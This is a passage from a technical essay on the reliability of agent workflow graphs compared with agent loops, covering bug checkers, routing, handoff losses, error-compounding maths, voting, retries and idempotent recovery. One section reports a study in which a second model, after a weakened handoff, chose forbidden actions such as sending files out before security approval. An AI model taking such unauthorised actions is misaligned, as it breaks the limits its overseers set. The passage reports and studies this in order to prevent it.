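| **Unrelated edit:** runs that left the memo unchanged | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Runs that brought in recruiting material | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Seconds | 33.5 | 55.0 | 7.9 |
| **Edited criteria:** consistency between documents (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
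| Seconds | 38.7 | 31.1 | 73.6 |

The second loop had exact information about what had changed but still put recruiting material into the memo every time, so information about an edit isn't enough to identify what depends on it. The graph was slower on the edited criteria because it reran the affected nodes one after another.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Each "loop" update was a single model call that rewrote the memo. The experiment didn't include an agent that could open files and edit them selectively, and such an agent might have left the memo alone. No loop received the list of dependencies either, so the results can't separate the value of knowing the dependencies from the value of having code enforce them.

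The graph's perfect record also depends on its edges being correct. If a shortage of clinicians should have changed the recommendation, the same mechanism would have kept an outdated memo in all three runs.

### Finding faults before the first run

Since the graph exists before the run, a program can check it for mistakes without calling a model. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe an email assistant with one branch for urgent messages and another for normal ones. A developer adds a drafting node to the normal branch but forgets to connect it to the sending node. Urgent replies go out, while normal ones silently stop at the draft. A program that follows every edge finds the missing connection immediately, whereas a test finds it only if it includes a normal message.

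Their tool can also check that a person approves every sensitive action. It removes the human nodes from its copy of the graph and looks for any remaining path to a sensitive tool, since such a path bypasses approval. Among 18 workflows that the researchers wrote themselves, the tool found five with structural faults and ten with no human node. These counts don't show how common the faults are in practice, because the researchers designed the set to include them.

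Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how developers had wired a workflow. About three quarters of these depended on behavior that the arrangement of nodes and edges doesn't show, such as whether a slot keeps both of two simultaneous writes. Their tool, APSIS, translates workflows from six frameworks into a common description that includes such behavior, then compares it with patterns for six kinds of bug. The examples below apply their categories to the insect graph.

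| Kind of bug | How it could appear in the insect graph | Share found from structure alone | Share found with behavior included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled or runaway workflow | `check` returns to `search` with no limit | 24% | 81% |
| Broken data handoff | `extract` returns plain text where `verify` expects a list | 79% | 84% |
| Misrouted dispatch | `check` names a node that doesn't exist | 64% | 88% |
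| Corrupted shared state | Parallel searches overwrite each other's sources | 31% | 81% |
| Unwired subflow | `verify` is a small graph of its own, and nothing passes it the source | 77% | 85% |
| Role or interrupt violation | `approve` runs before there is a draft | 78% | 89% |

The benchmark paired 135 faulty workflows with their repaired versions. All the faulty ones had passed their frameworks' own validation. APSIS detected 84% of them and raised a false alarm on 8% of the repaired ones, so 91% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, given the same workflows and a list of the six categories, flagged 77% to 88% of the faulty ones but also 49% to 67% of the repaired ones. That many false alarms would make them annoying to use as an automatic check.

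The researchers had derived their categories from 31 reports in the same collection that supplied the benchmark, so results on new code are better evidence than results on the benchmark. Across more than 40 open-source projects, APSIS found 36 previously unreported bugs. By publication, the maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One bug was in an example in NVIDIA's agent toolkit, where parallel nodes wrote summaries to a slot with no reducer. The example failed only on batches large enough for two writes to coincide. Another was in LangChain's function for building agents, where a router could return the name of a node missing from its list of routes, which crashed the run.

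*Agentproof* had checked structure in four frameworks by March 2026, although Chen and colleagues state that no earlier tool could validate workflow logic across frameworks. Their main advance is therefore the analysis of behavior, which raised overall detection from 50% to 84%. Neither tool checks what the model writes, so a graph can pass every test and still publish the 60% figure.

### Wrong turns at a router

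If a router picks the wrong edge, the result will be wrong even if every later node works correctly. *LogRouter* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about computer logs through keyword search, search by meaning or a database query. Its router, which looks for patterns of words, chose correctly for 18 of 19 questions about Linux logs. Across four sets of logs, its most common remaining mistake was choosing keyword search when a user asked about the behavior of a named component. The name triggered keyword search, although the answer required combining many lines of the log.

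Adding an edge for uncertain cases can limit the damage from routing errors. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of a deployed mobile voice assistant, rates sending a request to the wrong skill as high risk, because the assistant then does something the user didn't ask for. Marking a request as unclear is low risk, because it leads only to a clarifying question. A router that makes more errors could therefore be better if most of them lead to such a question.

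*Route Before Response* (2026), a paper on customer-service software, counts three errors separately: taking the wrong route, acting when the system should have stopped, and refusing when it had permission to act. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

### Details lost between nodes

Giving each node a short input saves tokens, but the node can't use anything that an earlier one left out. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with fixed pipelines for math problems. With a four-stage pipeline, Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the MATH-500 test when each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every stage also saw the original problem. A single call with no pipeline solved 79.5%, so for this model and task it would have been better not to build the graph.

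On a second math test, repeating the problem with nearly every word replaced by blanks didn't improve accuracy. The effect of leaving out the original problem depended heavily on the wording of one instruction. In a three-stage pipeline where one stage listed the quantities in the problem, Gemma scored 36.5 points lower when it wasn't shown the original problem again. The drop was 7.0 points when the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them".

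When only one stage could see the problem again, showing it to the stage after the lossy handoff helped more than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models tested. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier stage was slightly worse than showing it to neither.

This demonstration is strong but narrow. The 21 models were all open-weight, with at most 24 billion parameters, and the main tests were all mathematics. The loss was smaller on the one other task that the researchers could measure cleanly. The three newest models still lost between 10 and 37 points on MATH-500.

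In the insect graph, the developer could change `extract` to keep the counting method used for each figure, and could give `write` the original passages as well as the claims.

Information can also survive a handoff but stop affecting what happens next. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks with an unmet requirement, such as sending a file outside the company before a security review has approved it. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, a reviewing model correctly identified the requirement. The study then varied the handoff to a second model, which chose the action without seeing the full policy. Stating the requirement directly worked every time. Handoffs that put off responsibility for the requirement weakened or dropped it in 76.7% of cases, and the second model chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarizing weakened or dropped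 the requirement more often, in 97.2% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%.

The rates depend partly on the setup, because the second model was told not to let mere caveats stop it. When the researchers added four explicit fields to 64 damaged handoffs (a stop label, the condition to meet, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile), forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the second model to check for authorization, without repairing the handoffs, cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, so testing only the final action could miss the damage.

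In the insect graph, `verify` might find that counts from before and after 2009 are comparable only after rescaling. A summary can reduce that warning to a remark about limitations, and `write` may still lead with the 60%. If the warning has its own field in the state, code can block the edge to `write` until the rescaling is done.

Long chains can also lose information when each node summarizes the previous summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found losses at handoffs in all six models tested. Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, and it went away when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. Shared state makes this easy because a late node can read `sources` directly, but a result has to reach the state first. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that a useful finding is lost if the worker that computes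 it doesn't pass it on to whatever writes the final verdict.

### Output that doesn't fit

The next node also needs its input in a form it can read. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a graph that looks up an order, cancels it and emails the customer. Its Agent Framework compares each node's output type with the next node's input type when the program compiles, so it catches a mismatch before the program cancels anything. The check covers only the declared types, so a model can still fill a field with a useless value.

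*LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns plain-language rules about data into network and server settings. One request required hosts communicating with host 4 to go through a backup switch. The network component needed specific source-destination pairs, which the request didn't contain, so the parser produced an empty object. When told to keep health data in the EU, the model specified servers with the label `eu_region`, but no server had that label. A validator caught both errors. Without it, the empty object would have passed as a valid rule that restricted nothing.

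Format failures can mislead researchers too. Bu and colleagues mistook a collapse in formatting for a failure of reasoning, and retracted one of their headline results after finding that their program could read only 4.5% of a pipeline's answers.

Many developers seem not to plan specifically for bad model output. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows from n8n, a tool in which users connect nodes in a visual editor. Of 1,829 workflows that used n8n's error handling, the researchers could link that handling to a model's output in only 684. Their method was conservative, so the true number may be higher. In many of the others, the error handling may cover a search service outage but not a malformed list of claims from a model.

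## How errors add up, and what built-in checks change

Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before it, and one failed step ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then

$$P = p^n$$

If a job needs every step to succeed, and each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step job fails about 40% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of success still drops below one half by the 69th step. This is the simplest argument for a hand-built graph, because a graph has fixed places where a developer can put a check. Real runs break all of the calculation's assumptions, sometimes in ways that favor the agent loop.

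### A gate with one retry

Put a gate after each step. It catches a share $c$ of the faulty results and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the good ones. After a rejection, the program runs the step once more and accepts whatever comes back. A step can now succeed because the first result is good and passes, or because the gate rejects the first result, rightly or wrongly, and the second is good:

$$p' = p(1-f) + [\,pf + (1-p)c\,]\,p = p + p(1-p)(c-f)$$

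The shorter form on the right shows that the gate helps only if it rejects bad results more often than good ones. A gate that rejects at random has $c = f$, so it adds work without any benefit.

| Ten steps, $p = 0.95$ | Success per step | Success of the job |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.950 | 0.599 |
| $c = 0.8$, $f = 0$ | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| $c = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ | 0.983 | 0.845 |
| $c = 0.8$, $f = 0$, and a retry after a caught fault works half the time | 0.970 | 0.737 |

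The last row drops the assumption that a second attempt is as good as a first. A model that misread a source once may misread it again for the same reason, and then the gate loses about half its benefit. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives the general formula for a first attempt that succeeds with probability $p_0$ and later attempts that succeed with probability $p_1$. Within $K$ attempts, the chance of success is

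$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\bigl[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\bigr]$$

If the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = 0.95$ and each retry after a failure with probability $p_1 = 0.5$, the chance of success within three attempts is 0.9875. It would be 0.9999 if all three attempts were independent and each had a 0.95 chance. The drop after a failure can be large in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Some of that gap is probably due to selection, since difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time.

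A calculation like this still works when earlier results affect later steps, as long as repeated attempts at the same step are independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a bound for a program that allows $R$ attempts per step and keeps the first result that passes the gate. Let $\rho$ be the highest chance at any step that the gate rejects an attempt, and $\alpha$ the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong. After $n$ steps, everything is correct with probability at least $[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)]^n$. More attempts improve only the first factor. If one accepted result in a hundred is wrong, no number of retries can guarantee a probability above $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$ over a hundred steps.

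### Voting on every step

A program can also call the model several times for the same step and compare the answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, each call gives the right one with probability $p$, and the program stops when one answer leads by $k$ votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$. It contains $j$ wrong votes and $j+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Swapping every vote produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. Whatever $j$ is, the swapped sequence is $((1-p)/p)^k$ times as likely as the original. All the sequences pair up in this way, so the total chance of a wrong result is that same factor times the total chance of a right one. The two totals add up to 1, which gives

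$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.95$, requiring a lead of two votes raises each step's chance of success to 0.9972, and a lead of three raises it to 0.99985. The chance that ten steps all succeed is then 0.973 with a lead of two or 0.9985 with a lead of three, and each step takes an average of about 2.2 or 3.3 calls, respectively. If $p$ is below one half, voting lowers the chance of a right answer. For example, a lead of three lowers it from 0.4 to 0.23.

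*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The program decided each move separately with calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of disks, and the model returned the next move and the new arrangement. The program threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long replies were wrong about 10% of the time. It counted each remaining reply as a vote and accepted an answer once it led every other by three votes. All 1,048,575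 moves were correct.

Roughly one in a thousand of the shorter replies contained an error. At exactly that rate, a run with no voting would have a probability of about $10^{-456}$ of succeeding. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the probability to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed to keep the same overall reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

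Splitting the task this finely also keeps voting affordable. If each call made $m$ moves, a vote would be correct only if all $m$ moves were right. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows in proportion to $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the chance that the model gets a single move right. At $p = 0.95$, blocks of a hundred moves would cost about 160 times as much as single moves.

The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to plan. The arrangement of disks contains everything the next call needs, and each arrangement has one correct next move, so code can compare votes by exact match. The errors also mostly didn't repeat. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, although one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers accept that an ordinary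 program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test execution over many steps.

In the insect report, voting works well for judging quotations at `verify` because each verdict is yes or no. It works less well for searching and drafting, because there is no single correct next search and three drafts of the report will never match word for word. Calls to the same model may also make the same mistake. If one call fails to identify why the change of traps matters, the next two probably will too.

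*LEAD* (2026) shows this happening even in a puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where some moves are much harder than the rest and the model keeps giving the same wrong answer on them. Voting on each step until one answer leads by three votes fails. Allowing more votes doesn't help, as the formula predicts when the wrong answer is the more likely one. Meyerson and colleagues themselves warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long run fail.

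### How good the checker has to be

The gate in the table caught 80% of faults and rejected no correct output. Real checkers do worse, even on math answers, which are easier to judge than research. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews measurements of such checkers. On one math test, a language model acting as judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those rates, if each step has a 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.767. In a separate test with artificially corrupted answers, a specialized checker, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Those rates raise the chance slightly, to 0.800, but the program would have to rerun 42% of the steps instead of 19%.

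Some checks look only for signs that a job has finished. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had agents carry out 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and changes to bookings, and compared the resulting database with the correct one. A weaker check, for a clean ending alone, would have passed 85% of 79,853 failed runs. When the check also required that the agent had changed some record and that the last tool result contained no explicit error, it still passed 67%. A gate that catches only the remaining third of failures would raise the ten-step chain's success rate from 0.599 to about 0.70.

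Adding more gates helps only if they miss different faults. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the chance $a$ that a gate accepts a fault vary from fault to fault. If the gates never reject good results, the share of correct results among those that pass $k$ gates is

$$r_k = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[a^k]}$$

Suppose each gate passes 20% of faults. If every fault has an independent 20% chance of passing each gate, three gates let through 0.8% of faults. If instead the same fifth of faults pass every gate, three gates let through 20%, the same as one gate. A developer who adds two more judges based on the model that wrote the answer may be close to the second case. Checks that use different evidence are more likely to catch faults the others miss.

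### Faults that agents mend themselves

Agents often notice and fix their errors, which $p^n$ does not account for because it treats every error as making the job fail. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which coding agents built websites from design files, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents corrected 70.3% of 590 errors. If agents corrected the same share in the ten-step example, the job would succeed with probability 0.861. That is nearly as often as with the gate that catches 80% of errors, and a developer would not have to write any gates.

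Recovery depends heavily on feedback. The agents recovered from more than 85% of errors when a compiler or similar tool showed them what was wrong, but from only 17% when the signal was an ambiguous configuration problem. Those rates would give success probabilities of 0.927 and 0.655 for the job. Both figures are probably too high for a research report, because most of the recorded errors were failed tool calls, which usually produce an error message.

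Recovering from only some errors may help very little. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from some. Easier tasks could partly explain the 60.0% rate.

Other studies seem to disagree about how well agents recover because they start from different sets of runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful coding runs included a recovery from at least one error. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen took over from their own failed runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 fully recovered in at most 7.7% of cases. Looking only at successful runs overstates recovery and looking only at failed runs understates it, so neither figure can be used directly in the formula.

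A more realistic model has to track unrepaired faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$ at each step. At each later step, the agent repairs a contaminated run with probability $r$, or the fault becomes irreversible with probability $b$, so each fault ends in failure with probability $b/(b+r)$. With $q = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$ and $r = 0.2$, only 4.8% of 100-step runs contain no fault, yet 59% avoid irreversible failure. In this example, a 20% chance of repair at each step matters far more than a modest reduction in faults.

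### Handoffs

Every split in a task adds a handoff. If each of the nine handoffs between ten steps has a 98% chance of passing on everything the next step needs, the gated chain's chance of success falls from 0.886 to 0.739, about the same as when retries work only half the time. The four-stage math pipeline that did worse than a single call lost far more than this.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses a dataset of 1,642 runs by multi-agent systems to estimate the loss at handoffs. The annotations record some misalignment between agents in 53.3% of all runs and in 63.2% of runs by MetaGPT, in which agents play the roles of a software company. A typical MetaGPT run has four handoffs, so if they fail independently, each one fails about 22% of the time. A graph that passes data in named fields should lose less than agents that write each other messages, but the developer has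 to measure the loss before counting the benefit of any gates.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

A mistake in the context also makes the next mistake more likely. This clustering can increase the chance of a flawless run. Suppose steps never fail in half of all tasks and succeed 90% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is still 0.95, but ten steps succeed with probability $(1 + 0.9^{10})/2 = 0.674$, compared with 0.599 if every step had a 95% chance of success, because the faults are concentrated in the hard tasks.

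The failure rate may also depend on what a step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models on long streams of records. As the run grew, the models made more errors in recognizing whether a record had appeared before, but they handled the current record about equally well throughout and made no errors in the running count. Listing the earlier codes before each step helped somewhat. Adding irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. A node's short context can therefore make it more reliable as well as cheaper.

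The best-known model of agent failure over long tasks ignores all this detail. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then halves at regular intervals, like radioactive material:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as $h$, 90% on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long.

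Ord based his model on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, collected by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% length, which is within the margin of error. In METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% lengths across AI models were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths, so reliability fell somewhat faster than a constant failure rate implies. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were poor at recovering from errors. He didn't claim that the model would hold for other kinds of task.

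Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$. In this curve, $\kappa = 1$ means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $\kappa$ was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

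The difference is large at high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while $\kappa = 0.6$ implies it only on tasks of about 31 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the new one, and its estimates of the task length at which agents reach 99% success are about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that the true figures are unknown.

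*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that the curve isn't enough to determine whether the failure rate falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces a curve of the same shape, because the tasks that survive to the right-hand end are mostly easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. When Zhao simulated such a mixture, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53, although no task had a falling rate.

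Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. With a constant failure rate $\mu$, one run of a task of length $t$ succeeds with probability $e^{-\mu t}$, and two runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\mu t}$, the same as one run of a task twice as long. This holds for every value of $\mu$, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks. If the failure rate falls during a task, the single task that matches two successful runs in probability is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

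Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, it pointed to a rising rate for three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on, it pointed to a rising rate for none of ten models. Tasks may also get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans, which would look just like a rising rate. So little of the case for a falling rate remains, and it is again reasonable to start by assuming that the rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks.

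### Succeeding every time

Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task has a pass^20 close to zero, while a model that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a pass^20 of 60%.

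Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, shows how many of each model's failed runs were on tasks it never solved.

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all 20 times | Failed runs on tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 26% |
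| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate. With no check on the result, Astra is much safer for the tasks it can do. With a perfect check and 20 attempts, Kimi-K3 would solve 94% of the tasks and Astra 71%. Retries and votes therefore help an inconsistent model most. At least 70% of Astra's failures were on tasks where another identical attempt was very unlikely to help. Faulty tasks can't be the main reason, because Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507. These results are for whole tasks rather than single steps, but they suggest that the assumption of independent retries is now least accurate for some of the strongest models.

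Consistency hasn't risen steadily with ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and a set of customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Accuracy rose considerably across these releases, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

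Later results vary with the task. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent software requests, requiring all five runs to succeed lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 points, but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 26.3. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), on customer-management software, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% but succeeded in all three runs on 78.2% of tasks. On 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 33.3% in all three attempts and 37.5% in at least one, so further attempts added little. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 29.2% and 47.9%.

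*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested models on difficult software tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A graph that runs several attempts and tests them would do better with Opus 5.5, while a single unattended run would be safer with Astra.

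## Recovering from errors: planned routes and improvised repair

In a hand-built graph, the developer decides before the run how to handle a failed step, by retrying it or otherwise, and writes those responses in as edges, limits and saved states. In an agent loop, the model reads the error message and works out a response during the run. Either method can recover from a failed search. The choice between them matters more when the failed step may already have charged a customer, or when something goes wrong without producing an error message.

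### Planned repairs

Suppose the developer of the insect graph adds three nodes after `approve`. `publish` puts the report on a website, `inspect` opens the live page to check its figures and links, and `notify` emails the report to subscribers. The developer also plans for some failures:

```
search times out              -> search again, at most twice
search still fails            -> search_archive
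verify passes no claims       -> extract, at most once
the program crashes           -> resume from the last checkpoint
inspect finds a broken page   -> withdraw the page
nobody answers at approve     -> end after 7 days, unpublished
```

The first rule is to retry, which suits faults that go away by themselves, such as an overloaded server. The program usually waits longer before each attempt so that it doesn't add to the overload. Retries help less when the model caused the failure.

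If the search service is down all day, the program needs an alternative branch. `search_archive` gets papers from another provider, but only because the developer planned for a second source. That source may be worse. For example, if the archive has no papers from the last two years, the program needs to pass `write` the name of the branch that supplied its material.

The third rule returns the run to an earlier node. When `verify` rejects every claim, `extract` probably copied the quotations badly, and running `verify` again would only check the same bad quotations. The edge back should carry the rejected quotations and the reasons for rejecting them. Otherwise `extract` gets the same input and may well produce the same output.

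A checkpoint protects against failures of the program itself. If the program saves its state after each round of nodes and then crashes during `write`, it can reload the verified claims and continue from there. This saves money and keeps the run consistent, since a model that restarted at `split` might choose different topics.

The program undoes a completed action by taking a second action that cancels its effects, which engineers call compensation. `withdraw` removes the page, although some people may already have read it. No action can unsend an email, so the developer puts `notify` last, after every check that might fail. Compensation can also fail, for example if the website is down when the program tries to remove the page.

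The last resort is to ask a person, and the developer has to decide what happens if nobody replies. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design for running and repairing task graphs, sets a time limit on every wait for a person and cancels the node when the limit passes. The insect graph does the same, so a week without a reply is never treated as approval to publish.

### Retrying a search and retrying a payment

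If a program gets no reply to a request within 30 seconds, the request may never have arrived, or the service may have acted on it and the reply got lost. The program can safely repeat a search in either case, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. If 1% of 10,000 payments time out and the service had processed half of those, retrying them all charges 50 customers twice, while retrying none leaves 50 orders unpaid.

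Wei therefore wants every node labeled with its side effects. A program can freely repeat a request that only reads data, but not a database write. Nodes that write, delete or notify get fewer retries, and the program isn't allowed to start them speculatively alongside other nodes.

Programs usually make a payment safe to retry with an idempotency key, a unique identifier they send with every attempt at that payment. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A service that has already handled the identifier returns the original result and doesn't charge again. If an email service offers nothing similar, the program has to check the record of sent messages or ask a person before retrying.

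Checkpoints have the same weakness. Suppose `notify` sends its emails and the program crashes before recording that they were sent. The last checkpoint shows that `notify` hasn't run yet, so the resumed program sends everything again. To prevent this, the program has to save the identifier before it sends anything, and check that identifier with the service when it restarts.

Language models make retries harder because a model that repeats a step may produce a different request. It may reword an email or list the recipients in another order. If the program calculates the identifier from the text, the service treats the second email as a new one. In a graph, the developer can avoid this by having the model write the email in one node and ordinary code send it in the next, so that a retry repeats only the sending.

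In an agent loop, the model composes a new request on every turn. The harness can still prevent a duplicate payment by deriving the request's identifier from a stable value, such as the order number. OpenDev's check for repeated tool requests wouldn't be enough, because it allows two identical requests before it intervenes.

### A repair left to the model and a route written by hand

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of hand-written error handling, includes a good example of the kind of repair a loop makes. The task is to find the names and grades of some high school students in a database. The agent first queries a table called `high_schoolers` and gets an error because no such table exists. It then lists the tables and finds one called `highschooler`. After looking at that table's columns, it writes a new query and gets the answer.

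No rule in the program covers missing tables. The error message identifies the problem, and the database has a command that shows the right name. But people wrote this run as an example for the prompt, for the model to imitate, so some of the loop's apparent improvisation was also planned.

Wu and colleagues then turned the procedure into a state machine that lists the tables, inspects the relevant ones, writes a query and verifies the result. If a command returns an error, code moves the run to an error state, where the model's instructions are to explore the tables. Once the model has successfully inspected a table, the run returns to writing a query. The model still works out the repair, but the developer has decided in advance when the repair starts and where the run goes afterwards.

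On 1,034 database questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 63.7% with the state machine and 50.7% in a ReAct loop. Removing the error state, which left the verifying state to correct mistakes, lowered the state machine's score to 58.8% and raised the share of commands that failed from 6.8% to 11.6%. Removing instead the state that inspects the tables beforehand, which helps prevent errors, lowered the score by a similar amount, to 57.8%, and raised the share of failed commands to 17.0%.

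The researchers also rewrote the loop's worked examples to follow the better order of steps, without enforcing it. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 57.7%, closing more than half of the loop's gap with the state machine. GPT-4 Turbo improved only when code enforced the steps. The new examples lowered its score in the loop from 60.2% to 57.9%, while the state machine reached 69.3%. Both models date from 2023, and the researchers tested removing the error state only on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

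In ALFWorld, a household text game, a hand-built task graph had a state for picking up the wrong object, in which the model put the object down. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 83.3% of tasks with this graph and 55.5% in a ReAct loop. Most of the remaining failures ended in the state for finding and picking up the object, where the graph had no effective route for recovering from an unsuccessful search. In some of these failures, the model kept going back and forth between the same places.

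### When going back is worth the cost

*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) compares a ReAct loop with three kinds of graph to test how freely a graph should let an agent return to earlier subtasks. Each node in these graphs is a subtask, such as "find the pencil", that a model works on in a separate short agent loop. When that loop ends, another model updates a summary of the run and chooses the next node using conditions written in plain English.

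In the forward-only graph, this router can repeat the current subtask, move on to one that depends on it, or end the run. In the cyclic graphs, it can go from any subtask to any other. One cyclic design uses a new graph for each task, and the other uses one generic graph for a whole benchmark. The graphs had about three to nine nodes.

A model wrote all these graphs, including their conditions, so the study is only indirect evidence about hand-built ones. A developer would probably connect a few pairs of nodes where going back makes sense. The main runs also used gpt-4o-mini, a weak model, in every role. The researchers chose it because stronger agents solve nearly everything on some of these tests, which leaves little room for the graph to help.

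The three benchmarks were ALFWorld, TextCraft (a crafting game) and Finance-Agent (questions that require research in company filings). TextCraft-3 is the version with recipes three levels deep. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three sets of runs, and includes an extra test of the forward-only graph without retries.

| | ReAct loop | Forward-only, no retry | Forward-only, with retry | Cyclic, one per task | Cyclic, generic |
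|---|---|---|---|---|---|
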